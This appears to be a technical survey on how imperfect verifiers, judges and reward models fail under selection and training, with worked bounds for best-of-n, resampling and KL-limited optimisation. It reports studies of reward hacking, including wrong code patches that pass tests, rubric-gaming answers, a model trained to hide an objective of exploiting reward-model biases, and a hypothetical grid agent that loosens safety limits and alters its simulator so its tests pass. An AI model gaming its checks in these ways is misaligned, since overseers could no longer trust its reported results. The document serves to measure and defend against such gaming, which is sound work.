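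The search found no inputs that fooled the strict verifiers in 100 trials at any budget. This does not justify using the rule of three to conclude that the failure rate is below 3%. If a strict verifier rejects every wrong template in the pool, every search confined to the pool will fail, and trials after the first add no information. A policy can also write outputs that resemble none of the templates. Ray acknowledges that the zero applies only to the generated cases. In addition, one of the study's measures counts an exploit only when the faulty version accepts an output that the strict version rejects, so it could not detect a mistake that both versions share.

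Ray's replay of some of these cases on existing software shows another way that finding zero errors can be uninformative. The jsonschema validator accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but it had failed to parse any of them, so the test never reached its rules. The math-verify library accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten came from one category, where the text contains the right value but lacks the marked final answer that Ray's format requires, so a designer with a looser format might not count accepting them as an error.

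Ray's study shows why search can beat sampling when faults have a pattern. Depending on the type of task, between 51% and 89% of fresh cases fooled a faulty verifier but not its strict partner. When Ray slightly altered the cases that had fooled only the faulty verifier and tried again, the share rose to 100% for all three types. The experiments ran on an ordinary computer, so developers have little excuse for missing these particular mistakes.

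### Searches guided by a model

Reward models have no list of known programming mistakes to build templates from. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) instead uses the reward model's own scores to direct the search. Its method, REFORM, writes a response one token at a time. To find a bad response with a high score, REFORM starts from a language model trained on reversed preferences, which tends to write what people would reject. It takes that model's most likely next tokens and chooses among them by the reward model's score, with an adjustment for fluency. To find a good response with a low score, it starts from a well-behaved model and favors tokens that lower the score.

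A response counts as a failure only if it is clearly bad and the reward model ranks it above a good response, or if it is clearly good and the model ranks it below a bad one. The response's quality has to be checked because steering a bad response towards a high score may simply improve it. Pathmanathan and Huang used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 for this check, so the results depend on those two models' judgments.

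Pathmanathan and Huang compared REFORM with random edits and with prompting a language model to vary named attributes of a response, using 512 test examples from each of two safety datasets. All three methods could find bad responses that scored too high, but only REFORM was effective at finding good responses that scored too low. They conclude that some failures depend on the particular reward model, and that general rules of thumb will miss them.

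Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, search for general biases instead of single failures. A language model proposes features that might raise the score, and other models rewrite responses to add or remove each feature. The search keeps features that raise the reward model's score but make responses worse according to a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then tries variations on them. On the Skywork reward model that leads RewardBench 2, the search proposed 17 biases in 7 of 20 subject areas, and 10 held up on new prompts. In follow-up tests of one bias, the reward model gave higher scores to responses with invented details about events that never happened. The judge preferred those responses in only 16% of comparisons.

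The search also discovered, partly by chance, that the reward model gave higher scores to responses with a certain typographical flaw. The search considered typography only because one of its starting responses happened to contain a typo. Typos lowered the score, and the first variation lowered it even more, but the next variation raised it. Without that one typo, the search might have found no sign of the problem.

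### Rubrics for questions with no honest answer

Judges often grade against a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each, and developers increasingly have a language model write it. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested such rubrics on 169 questions that demand a conclusion the supplied evidence cannot support, so an honest answer has to explain why it can't. Each question comes with a certificate, hidden from the rubric writer, that lists which claims the evidence does and does not permit.

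In this test, the model under test writes a rubric from the question and the evidence. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer meant to score as highly as possible. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores this answer and a prewritten honest one. Opus 5 then acts as an oracle and decides whether the attacking answer violates the certificate. The rubric fails if a violating answer scores at least as high as the honest one.

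One question asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, and the evidence provided reported no prevention trials. On one criterion, the rubric gave full marks for a probability of zero, even though a lack of trials doesn't show that the drug has no effect. The attacking answer scored 100, and the honest one scored 36.

Qin and colleagues gave 150 questions to all eleven rubric writers. On these, the attack succeeded against 8% of rubrics from the best model and 26% from the worst. On 45 questions chosen because at least two of three reference models had already failed on them, the range was 36% to 98%. Rubrics written to match the certificates failed on none of the 45. Even if those questions were a random sample, that result would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 6.4% against this attacker, and it sets no limit for other attackers.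 Qin and colleagues note that their attacker is a language model and may miss the best attack, so the rates are not upper limits.

The failure rates also depend on the oracle, the model that decides whether an answer is wrong. Qin and colleagues changed only the oracle and kept the same 45 rubrics, attacking answers and scores. The share of rubrics that failed was 33.3% with Opus 5, 75.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The other two oracles also flagged all 15 answers that Opus 5 flagged. Those 15 are probably real failures, although all three oracles used the same certificates and could make the same mistakes. It is unclear whether the search found real failures among the other answers.

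### Wrong patches that pass the tests

Code gives a firmer check, because an evaluator can run a suspicious program next to a correct one. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, took 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches (code changes) that would pass each task's tests without fixing the issue. It succeeded on nine tasks at the first attempt, and on five more in two further rounds, in which it could learn from its failed attempts. The first version of the paper gave the total of 14 as 28.5%, and Gupta and Joshi's survey repeats that figure.

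In November 2026, Rajan compared the patches that had passed with the real fixes. On three of the 14 tasks, the only patch that had passed was the real fix, which the attacker had written while trying to write a wrong patch. That leaves 11 tasks, and stricter definitions of a wrong patch lower the number further.

| What counts as a successful attack | Tasks out of 49 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker meant the passing patch to be wrong | 14 | 28.6% |
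| The passing patch also behaves differently from the real fix | 11 | 22.4% |
| A human reader also calls it a hack | 8 | 16.3% |
| It differs from the real fix on an input the issue describes | 4 | 8.2% |

The rate rises again with a stronger attacker. Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 57.8% of tasks when it could see 30 lines of the real fix, and on 32.0% when it could not. These rates use the definition in the second row, so some of the patches may be valid alternative fixes. A search rate therefore depends on the attacker and its budget as well as the verifier. It measures the share of tasks with at least one known failure, and the share of a policy's outputs that the tests wrongly accept could be much lower.

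Repeating a search gives some idea of what a single search misses. Over three runs, Sonnet 5.5 with the 30 lines succeeded at least once on 35 tasks and at least twice on 29. The other six tasks were each found in only one run, so each run found an average of two tasks that the other two missed. A fourth run would probably add at most two more. This suggests that this attacker had found nearly all it could, but a different attacker might find others.

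### Whether repair exhausts the failures

Once a search has found a failure, developers usually fix it and search again. Rajan tried this on the eight tasks in the repair set that the attacker could really exploit. A language model wrote extra tests to block the wrong patches. A judge then read the tests and judged seven of the eight tasks repaired, but when Rajan ran the tests, only one repair worked. In another run, the pipeline discarded any test that failed on the real fix, which removed 65 of the 105 tests with a clear result. The judge counted five repairs in that run, and running the tests confirmed two. Because of a bug, the second run targeted different patches from the ones in the audit, so the two runs are only roughly comparable. Gupta and Joshi cite nine repairs out of eleven, but that figure comes from the first version of the paper and relied on the judge.

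Rajan's later repairs are much better. A repair now counts only if its test passes on the correct solution and fails on the wrong one. The developers of SWE-bench Pro V2 released it after 404 hours of repair work, but a search with at most two attempts per task still found confirmed wrong patches that passed the tests on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. Rajan wrote a working test for each of the 23. These tests block the patches that the search found, but other wrong patches may still pass.

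The evidence on judges is similar. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that searched for short texts that make a judge approve wrong answers, then hardened the judge by retraining it to reject them. During later training runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and hardening prevented all eight of the collapses that false positives had caused. But a fresh search against the hardened judges found new texts that made them accept between 8.75% and 31% of wrong answers. The first search had exceeded 90% on most combinations of judge and dataset, so hardening reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. One round of hardening doesn't show whether further rounds would bring the rate close to zero.

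Changing the search method can also uncover failures that repair and testing missed. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), the process reward model resisted gradient attacks, but a trained policy fooled it. Gupta and Joshi report that 43% of the reward the policy gained in training disappeared when its solutions were reworded. The policy had learned a style that the reward model scored highly. Gradient attacks usually change a given text piece by piece, which may be why they did not find a new style for whole solutions.

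### When nobody had a reason to cheat

A training run or automated search may show no gaming because the verifier is sound, or because gaming it would have gained almost nothing. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, found the second explanation to be true of their own system. Their agent designs machine-learning models and gives reasons for its choices, such as the importance of a certain feature of the data. The verifier tests each claim by acting against it, for instance by removing the feature and retraining, and measures how much accuracy drops. Its score is the average drop per claim.

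An agent could raise this average by leaving out claims that make no difference. Dropping one such claim out of k multiplies the score by k/(k − 1). Whether this is worth doing depends on how much the score counts toward the objective. Lee and colleagues define a pressure ratio, ρ, as the verifier's average weighted contribution to the objective divided by the standard deviation of accuracy across the agent's designs. Dropping a useless claim improves the objective by at most ρ/(k − 1) standard deviations of accuracy.

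In the system's normal configuration, ρ was between 0.007 and 0.089. On a credit-scoring task, ρ was 0.012 and the agent made about 11.6 claims per design, so dropping one claim would have gained about a thousandth of a standard deviation, which normal variation in accuracy would have hidden. Lee and colleagues call the absence of gaming under these conditions uninformative.

They then raised the verifier's weight until ρ reached about 42 on one task and 64 on another, but the number of claims still did not fall. When they told the agent to make fewer claims, it cut them by 18% to 35% on four of the six tasks, so it could produce shorter lists. But the agent's feedback never mentioned the number of claims, no run had more than 38 proposals, and 15 runs per task could reveal only a strong trend. Lee and colleagues attribute the result mainly to this set-up and do not present it as evidence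 that the verifier is robust.

The verifier did worse when the agent could query it before committing to its claims. On the credit task, the share of claims that passed rose from 40% to 50%, while the verifier's score on held-out data fell by about half. Part of that fall may come from how the score treats small designs.

Models that are similarly able to exploit a verifier can also differ in how often they do so without being asked. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* trained models on 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit in coding tasks, then tested them on 13 new kinds. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35%. Without that request, GPT-OSS exploited about 25% of cases and Qwen under 5%. An evaluator who only observed Qwen without that request would have seen few of the test suite failures it could find when asked.

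### Measuring a search with planted failures

Even a thorough search can have little power to find some kinds of failure. Rajan gave an agent an hour on each task in Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific computing tasks, and told it to study the grader and try at least three types of attack. The agent scored zero on all 61 tasks that finished. Rajan then took correct outputs for 40 of the tasks and corrupted them with simple rules, such as rescaling numbers or shuffling rows, much as a metamorphic audit does. Five graders accepted outputs that were clearly wrong. The agent had attacked four of those five and found nothing. Missing all four known failures is compatible with a chance of finding such a failure anywhere from zero to 53%, so the 61 zeros are weak evidence against failures of this type.

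Evaluators can measure a search's power, the probability that it finds a fault that exists, by planting known faults in copies of the verifier. They run the search without telling the searchers what the faults are and count how many it finds. If it finds s of S planted faults, its estimated power, π, is s/S. Suppose a real fault is as easy to find as a planted one. The search then misses it with probability 1 − π. If the probability of a fault was q before the search, it is q(1 − π)/(1 − qπ) after a search that finds nothing. If there are j faults and the search finds each independently with probability π, it misses all of them with probability (1 − π)ʲ.

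| Power of the search | Chance of a fault after a clean search, starting from 50% | Number of faults ruled out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | None |
| 35% | 39% | 7 or more |
| 80% | 17% | 2 or more |
| 95% | 5% | 1 or more |

At the 35% that EleutherAI's models achieved, a search that finds no faults barely changes the odds that the verifier has any. Even at 95%, such a search is evidence about the number of faults but doesn't limit ε, because a single remaining fault could affect one output in a billion or one in ten.

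The share of planted faults that a search finds is only an estimate of its power. If a search finds all of 20 planted faults, its true power could still be as low as 86%, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that its power is at least 95%, it would have to find all of 59 planted faults. Planted faults also help estimate how many real faults a search missed. If it finds 7 of 20 planted faults and 3 real ones, the verifier probably had about 8.6 real faults (3/0.35), so five or six remain.

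All of this depends on planted faults being about as hard to find as real ones. If we treat Ray's faulty verifiers as planted faults, the template search had a power of nearly 100% within four queries. But Ray designed both the faults and the cases, so the figure applies only to mistakes Ray had thought of. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy also planted biases to check how many their search would recover. In a fairer test, one team would plant the faults and another would run the search.

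Evaluators would also need a separate estimate for each kind of fault. To test whether language models notice cheating, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian built a set of 517 coding transcripts covering 54 kinds of exploit (*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, 2026). Gupta and Joshi report that the detector's average score rose from 0.45 to 0.63 out of 1 when it could compare ten transcripts. On exploits that depend on the meaning of the task, scores stayed between 0 and 0.4.

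Access to a model's internals also matters. In an experiment reported on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, researchers trained a version of Llama 3.3 70B to pursue the hidden objective of pleasing reward models by exploiting their biases. Simple black-box audits failed to uncover this objective. A white-box method found an internal feature related to reinforcement learning that was active when the model exploited those biases, though the researchers are unsure whether this would have led an auditor to the objective.

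Failures that policies found in earlier training runs would probably make better test cases than invented ones, because we already know a policy can reach them.

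## Choosing the best of many outputs

In the earlier best-of-1,000 example, an error that occurred in one of every 10,000 outputs affected nearly one in ten delivered answers. How much selection magnifies an error depends on how many outputs the system draws and which of them score highest.

### How far selection can magnify a rare failure

Call an output a failure if it is wrong and the verifier overrates it, and let ε be the probability that a single output from the policy is a failure. Best-of-n can return a failure only if at least one of the n outputs is a failure, so the probability of returning one is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. The probability equals this bound if failures always score highest.

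Suppose ε is one in 100,000. A test on 1,000 random outputs has only a 1% chance of including a failure, but choosing the best of 100,000 outputs can return a failure 63% of the time. A verifier could therefore pass a fair test and then pick wrong answers in most uses.

The danger is much smaller if some correct answers outscore the failures. Suppose one output in 1,000 is correct and scores higher than any failure. Best-of-n then returns a failure only if the batch contains a failure and none of these high-scoring correct outputs. With ε still at 10⁻⁵, the chance of returning a failure peaks at about 0.37% near n = 1,000 and is practically zero by n = 100,000.

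An evaluator can look for high-scoring failures by checking the outputs the verifier scores highest instead of random ones. If one output in 100,000 is a failure (ε = 10⁻⁵) and failures score highest, five runs of best-of-100,000 have a 99% chance of selecting at least one. The policy has to write 500,000 outputs and the verifier has to score them, but a person checks only five. The result applies only to that policy and to best-of-n with n up to 100,000, and the person must be able to recognise the error.

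Some systems select among partial outputs at every step. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* points out that seemingly benign verifier errors can then accumulate into catastrophic failures. If a system picks the best of 100 candidates at each of 50 steps, a failure has 5,000 chances to appear instead of 100. At ε = 10⁻⁵ per candidate, this raises the limit from 0.1% to 4.9%.

### A limit for any change in the policy

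Training also shifts a policy towards high scores, but it has no n to put into the formula. A more general limit uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a new policy Q has moved from the original policy P. It is the average of ln(Q(x)/P(x)) over outputs x drawn from Q, measured in nats. If every output that Q produces is twice as likely under Q as under P, the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

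Suppose the new policy has moved by K nats and now fails with probability δ. Sorting outputs into just two groups, failures and the rest, cannot increase the divergence, so

K ≥ δ ln(δ/ε) + (1 − δ) ln((1 − δ)/(1 − ε)).

The terms δ ln δ + (1 − δ) ln(1 − δ) never fall below −ln 2, and the term (1 − δ) ln(1/(1 − ε)) is never negative. The right-hand side is therefore at least δ ln(1/ε) − ln 2, and rearranging gives

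δ ≤ (K + ln 2)/ln(1/ε).

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n for the KL divergence, in nats, between the best-of-n policy and the original policy. This is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.5 for n = 100,000. The table compares the KL limit with the direct limit, 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

| Original failure rate | Best-of-1,000, direct limit | Best-of-1,000, KL limit | Best-of-100,000, direct limit | Best-of-100,000, KL limit |
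|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 96% | 100% | None |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% | 57% | 63% | 97% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0001% | 32% | 0.01% | 54% |
| 1 in 2¹²⁸ | Practically 0 | 7.4% | Practically 0 | 13% |

The KL limit is weak for best-of-n because it must hold for every policy at the same distance from the original, including one that moves probability straight onto the failures. If the original failure rate is one in 100,000, such a policy could fail 57% of the time at a distance of 5.9 nats. Best-of-1,000 is the same distance from the original but fails at most 1% of the time.

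For very small shifts, the simple formula overstates how high the failure rate can go. With ε = 10⁻⁵ and K = 0.01 nats, it allows a failure rate of up to 6.1%, while solving the full inequality gives a limit of 0.23%, which is still about 230 times the original rate.

The KL limit is therefore useful only when ln(1/ε) is much larger than K. Training can easily make K too large, because divergence adds up over an output. An average shift of 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. For a failure behind a 128-bit secret, however, the limit is still useful after a shift of that size. It holds even for a policy that has learned the secret, provided that policy is still within K nats of the original.

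### Resampling until the verifier accepts

A developer can also draw outputs one at a time and deliver the first that the verifier accepts. If a share θ of the policy's outputs is correct, the share of accepted outputs that are correct is

θ(1 − false negative rate) / [θ(1 − false negative rate) + (1 − θ)(false positive rate)].

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct outputs and 5% of wrong ones. On a hard task where only 1% of outputs are correct, it accepts 90 correct outputs and 495 wrong ones out of 10,000, so only 15.4% of accepted outputs are correct. On an easier task where half of all outputs are correct, 94.7% of accepted outputs are correct at the same error rates.

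More attempts don't raise this ceiling. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves that the chance of delivering a correct answer within N attempts is the ceiling multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ, where s is the chance that the verifier accepts a given output (here 5.85%).

| Attempts | Chance that at least one is correct | Chance of delivering a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.0% |
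| 100 | 63.4% | 15.3% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 15.4% |

For 95% of accepted answers on this task to be correct, the judge's false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.05%. By the rule of three, an evaluator would need to see the judge reject about 6,300 wrong outputs in a row to establish a rate that low.

Current verifiers can be much further from this target on research-level mathematics. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested verifiers that may reject at most 5% of valid solutions. On a set of research problems called FirstProof-Eval, a vote among repeated judgments by gpt-oss-120b rejected 35.9% of invalid solutions. The paper's own method, in which a model proposes specific errors and a trained model checks each one, rejected 62.3%. If 1% of candidates were valid, an expert would have to review about 68 accepted candidates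 for each valid one with the vote, about 40 with the new method, and 100 candidates without a verifier.

#### The ceiling in programming tasks

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) gave an early statement of this ceiling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used the original tests of two sets of short programming exercises, HumanEval and MBPP, as the verifier, and much larger test suites as the ground truth. Among programs that passed the original tests, those by weaker models were more likely to fail the larger suites. For several models, the programs that passed were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so those models could not have matched GPT-4o by resampling, however many attempts they made.

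This finding is compatible with the evidence that verifiers miss more errors by stronger models, because Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of passing programs that are wrong, whereas a false positive rate is the share of wrong programs that pass. Suppose a weak model is right 30% of the time and the tests pass 10% of its wrong programs, while a strong model is right 90% of the time and the tests pass 30% of its wrong programs. The tests are worse at catching the strong model's errors, yet only 3% of its passing programs are wrong, compared with 19% of the weak model's. Iyengar found that false positive rates rise with the ability of the model writing the programs on HumanEval, MBPP and a third set of programming problems.

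Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worthwhile if a wrong program does harm. They gave a correct program a value of 1, a wrong one a negative value, and no program a value of 0. If a wrong program has a value of −4, accepting a program is worthwhile only if it has more than an 80% chance of being correct. At that value, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even with computation treated as free. Easy tasks soon produce a correct program, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong.

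The results come from short exercises with human-written tests, so the best number of attempts could differ in other settings. But the ceiling applies to any verifier with a false positive rate above zero on the task.

#### Asking the verifier again

Judging each output several times and taking a majority vote can lower the ceiling rather than raise it. Suppose half of all outputs are correct, and each judgment accepts a correct output 90% of the time. Of the wrong outputs, 20% are deceptive. Each judgment accepts a deceptive output 60% of the time and never accepts the other wrong outputs. A single judgment then accepts 90% of correct outputs and 12% of wrong ones, so 88% of accepted outputs are correct. A majority vote over very many judgments accepts every correct output but also every deceptive one, so the share drops to 83%.

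Iyengar proves that extra votes lower the ceiling if and only if they multiply false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Real judges met this condition on MATH-500, where a third of wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges, but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

### Accuracy at the top of the score range

Many verifiers give each output a score, and the developer sets the threshold for acceptance. Each threshold has a false positive rate, F, and accepts some share of correct outputs, T. Plotting T against F for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A threshold that accepts everything is at the top right, and very strict thresholds are near the left edge, where F is close to zero.

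Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that, for a given question, this curve and the policy's accuracy θ fully determine how well selection works. The accuracy of best-of-n is

1 − n(1 − θ) ∫₀¹ ψ(F)ⁿ⁻¹ dF,

where ψ(F) is the chance that a random output scores below the threshold with false positive rate F. The batch contains n(1 − θ) wrong outputs on average, and the integral gives the chance that all the other outputs score lower than a given wrong one.

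As n grows, only the left end of the curve matters. If the curve starts at T = 0 with slope r, the accuracy of best-of-n approaches θr/(θr + 1 − θ), as does the accuracy of resampling when the threshold gets stricter. The slope r is how many times more likely a correct output is than a wrong one to get a top score. If 1% of outputs are correct, r must be about 1,900 for accuracy to approach 95%. If some threshold accepts a few correct outputs and no wrong ones, accuracy approaches 100%.

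Measurements with small n reveal little about how a verifier performs at large n. Suppose half of all outputs are correct. One verifier scores every correct output above every wrong one. A second does the same, except that it gives its highest score to one in every 10,000 wrong outputs. Best-of-10 selects a correct output 99.90% of the time with the first verifier and 99.85% with the second, and a benchmark of 1,000 questions is too small to detect the difference reliably. Best-of-100,000 selects a correct output practically always with the first verifier, but only 0.7% of the time with the second.

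Dorner and colleagues prove this in general. Whenever the accuracy of best-of-n levels off below 100%, there are other verifiers that give almost the same accuracy up to any chosen n, but with which accuracy eventually approaches zero or 100%. If a higher score always means that an output is at least as likely to be correct, accuracy never falls as n grows, so the drop to zero is impossible. Even then, early results cannot rule out an eventual rise to 100%.

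Their experiments show a milder version of the problem. They had Qwen3-1.7B answer GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and used two larger Qwen3 models as verifiers. The two verifiers did equally well with few samples, but their results diverged as the number of samples grew. On one question, several verifiers gave almost the same accuracy up to best-of-3 but differed beyond that.

Verifiers with coarse scores are easier to check. If a judge grades from 0 to 10, best-of-n with a large n ends up choosing at random among the outputs that got a 10. The accuracy of best-of-n on a question then approaches the share of those outputs that are correct. An evaluator can estimate that share by checking a sample of them.

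A developer may also not need an accurate forecast. Iyengar's method, SPLIT, uses a small labelled pilot to choose how many outputs to draw, from which models, and how often to judge them. On new tasks, its choices came within 0.8 percentage points of the best available. SPLIT only has to rank the options correctly, so an error that affects them all equally does no harm. It did no better than fitting a curve at predicting accuracy when the top-scoring output is chosen.

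### Selection with a limit on how far the policy moves

Developers often limit how far selection or training may move a policy. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) examines what an imperfect verifier can achieve within such a limit. Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one probability distribution into another with the least change, measured here by the probability that an output has to change. The paper's limit, β, caps the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one, averaged over outputs from the new policy.

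With a perfect verifier, the best accuracy within the limit is θ + √(θ(1 − θ)(β − 1)), capped at 100%. The table applies their formulas to the hard task above, where 1% of outputs are correct and the judge accepts 90% of correct outputs and 5% of wrong ones.

| Limit β | Accuracy with a perfect verifier | Accuracy with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.9% | 4.6% |
| 17 | 40.8% | 15.3% |
| 50 | 70.6% | 15.4% |
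| 100 or more | 100% | 15.4% |

Mukherjee and colleagues divide this pattern into three regimes. In the first, both accuracies rise as the limit loosens, and the gap between them widens. In the second, whether the gap grows or shrinks depends on how strict the verifier is. This judge accepts more outputs than are correct, so its accuracy has already reached the resampling ceiling and the gap keeps growing. The gap can shrink if a verifier accepts fewer outputs than are correct. In the third, loosening the limit changes nothing. Experiments with Qwen3 models closely followed the predicted curves.

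The gap depends partly on Youden's index, the share of correct outputs accepted minus the share of wrong ones accepted. This index contains the same information as balanced accuracy, and neither is enough to choose a verifier for heavy selection. For example, the judge in the table has an index of 0.85, and so does a verifier that accepts 85% of correct outputs and no wrong ones. Yet only 15.4% of the outputs the judge accepts are correct, compared with 100% for the other verifier.

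### Fitted curves for over-optimisation

The results so far apply to outputs that are either right or wrong. In 2022, Gao and colleagues studied quality on a continuous scale. Because human labels were expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth and called it the gold model. They trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the gold model's labels for pairs of responses. They then selected responses by proxy score and measured the gold model's scores for them.

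The gold score first rose and then fell, a pattern called over-optimisation. For best-of-n, the change in gold score fitted the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). This formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed with n up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores.

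Best-of-n approaches and passes the peak slowly as n grows, because its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. If the peak is at 6 nats, best-of-n reaches it when n is about 1,100. The curve returns to its starting value when d doubles, which quadruples the divergence to 24 nats. If the formula still held there, this would take an n of about 72 billion. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach a similar gold score, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare the two methods.

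The fall in the gold score requires some error other than ordinary random noise in the proxy, such as bad responses that get very high proxy scores. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, and the gold scores were also normally distributed, selecting a response with a higher proxy score would always raise the expected gold score, though by less than the proxy score rises.

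*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) revised these laws to include the amount of training data. In its formula, the gain in quality grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. The paper tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

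The theory behind it assumes that the quality of each response is drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A shift of K nats can then raise average quality by at most σ√(2K). The data also limit the gain, because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about any others. If a share p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, the gain is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

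For pM = 300, the data limit is about 3.6σ, and moving the policy by more than 6.4 nats cannot raise that limit. A thousand times as much data raises it to only 5.2σ. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting K grow in line with ln(pM).

Both studies report average quality as judged by a gold model and do not measure rare failures. An error that the gold and proxy models share would count as a success. The newer theory also assumes that any labelling noise is independent across comparisons, which excludes systematic errors such as a consistent preference for invented details. A developer could stay within the recommended K and still select a response that the proxy badly overrates.

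### When strong optimisation of a fixed objective must end badly

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a much stronger claim, that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable agent optimising a fixed objective will do worse than one that acts at random, unless the designer supplies an enormous amount of information about what people want. They call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold between two baselines. The upper baseline is the value of a policy chosen without knowledge, such as that of an untrained robot that falls over and lies still. The lower baseline is the value of expertly pursuing an arbitrary goal.

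The main theorem has these conditions:

- The designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment, and the objective scores only outcomes, however the agent brings them about.
- The agent knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected score.
- The true values of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, so knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about another.
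- Those values are also independent of which outcomes the agent can bring about.

Let p be the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could achieve for any particular outcome. To avoid catastrophe, the objective must contain at least D/p bits of information about the designer's true preferences. D is the KL divergence, in bits, between a coin that lands heads with probability equal to the safety threshold and one that lands heads with probability close to the lower baseline.

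A simple case shows where the division by p comes from. Suppose outcomes fall into a billion groups, and the environment makes only one group possible. The designer doesn't know which one, so the objective has to give its highest score to a safe outcome in nearly every group. If the threshold is 0.5 and the lower baseline is about 0.01, D is 2.3 bits and the objective needs 2.3 billion bits. A comparison between two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 billion comparisons.

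By Marklund and colleagues' analysis, D depends on the information needed to pick out a safe outcome, which can be much less than a full description. They nevertheless suggest a far higher figure for a coding agent, millions or billions of terabytes, because describing a single outcome in full might take terabytes. For D to reach even one terabyte, safe outcomes would have to be rarer than one in 2 to the power of eight trillion.

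The theorem barely constrains a verifier that grades written answers. A policy can write any text, so for a single question p is 1, and the requirement in the example falls to 2.3 bits. With a million equally likely questions, p is one in a million and the requirement is 2.3 million bits, but only if the right answer to one question reveals nothing about the others. Addition does not meet that condition. A few lines of code can check every sum correctly, so no amount of optimisation will make that checker accept a wrong answer.

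Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to outcomes that fall into clusters with the same value, but still assume the clusters are independent of one another. They leave other forms of generalisation to future work. Whether the theorem applies to a judge or reward model therefore depends mainly on how far the model can generalise from its training data.

The theorem also assumes full optimisation, which best-of-n doesn't reach. Marklund and colleagues prove that even an objective with very little information can improve on the upper baseline if the agent optimises it gently enough. They call this Goldilocks' law, but developers can't use it to work out how much optimisation is safe for a particular verifier. Developers can also correct an objective as they see its results, which the main theorem excludes.

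The conditions fit best when a verifier scores the long-term results of an agent's actions. In one example, a coding agent manages the software for an energy grid, and its score depends on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer who foresaw this could forbid it, but would also have to anticipate every other way the agent could raise its score. Those ways depend on details of the grid that the designer may not know.

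## Training a model against a verifier

Even a small reinforcement learning experiment, with 500 training steps and 256 outputs per step, tests the verifier on 128,000 outputs. Each step makes accepted outputs more likely in the next, so if the policy sometimes produces an output that the verifier wrongly accepts, training can make that rare error common.

The algorithm described earlier, which compares several responses to the same problem, is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Gupta and Joshi point out that it amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives. Suppose training removed every output that the verifier rejects and left the relative frequencies of the accepted outputs unchanged. Sampling from the trained policy would then be equivalent to resampling from the original policy until the verifier accepted an output. On the hard task from the previous section,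 the judge would accept everything the trained policy produced, but only 15.4% of it would be correct. Real policies also generalise from one output to others, so their accuracy can be well above or below this figure.

### Random errors

Suppose a verifier makes errors at random, so that the chance of an error depends only on whether the output is correct. A correct output then earns an average reward of 1 − false negative rate, and a wrong output earns an average reward equal to the false positive rate. The difference between them is

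J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate.

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the reward that correct and wrong outputs have in common and leaves a training signal proportional to Youden's index, J. A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and the judge on the hard task, with error rates of 5% and 10%, has a J of 0.85. The judges of student feedback that accepted 96% of valid items and 75% of invalid ones would have a J of 0.21.

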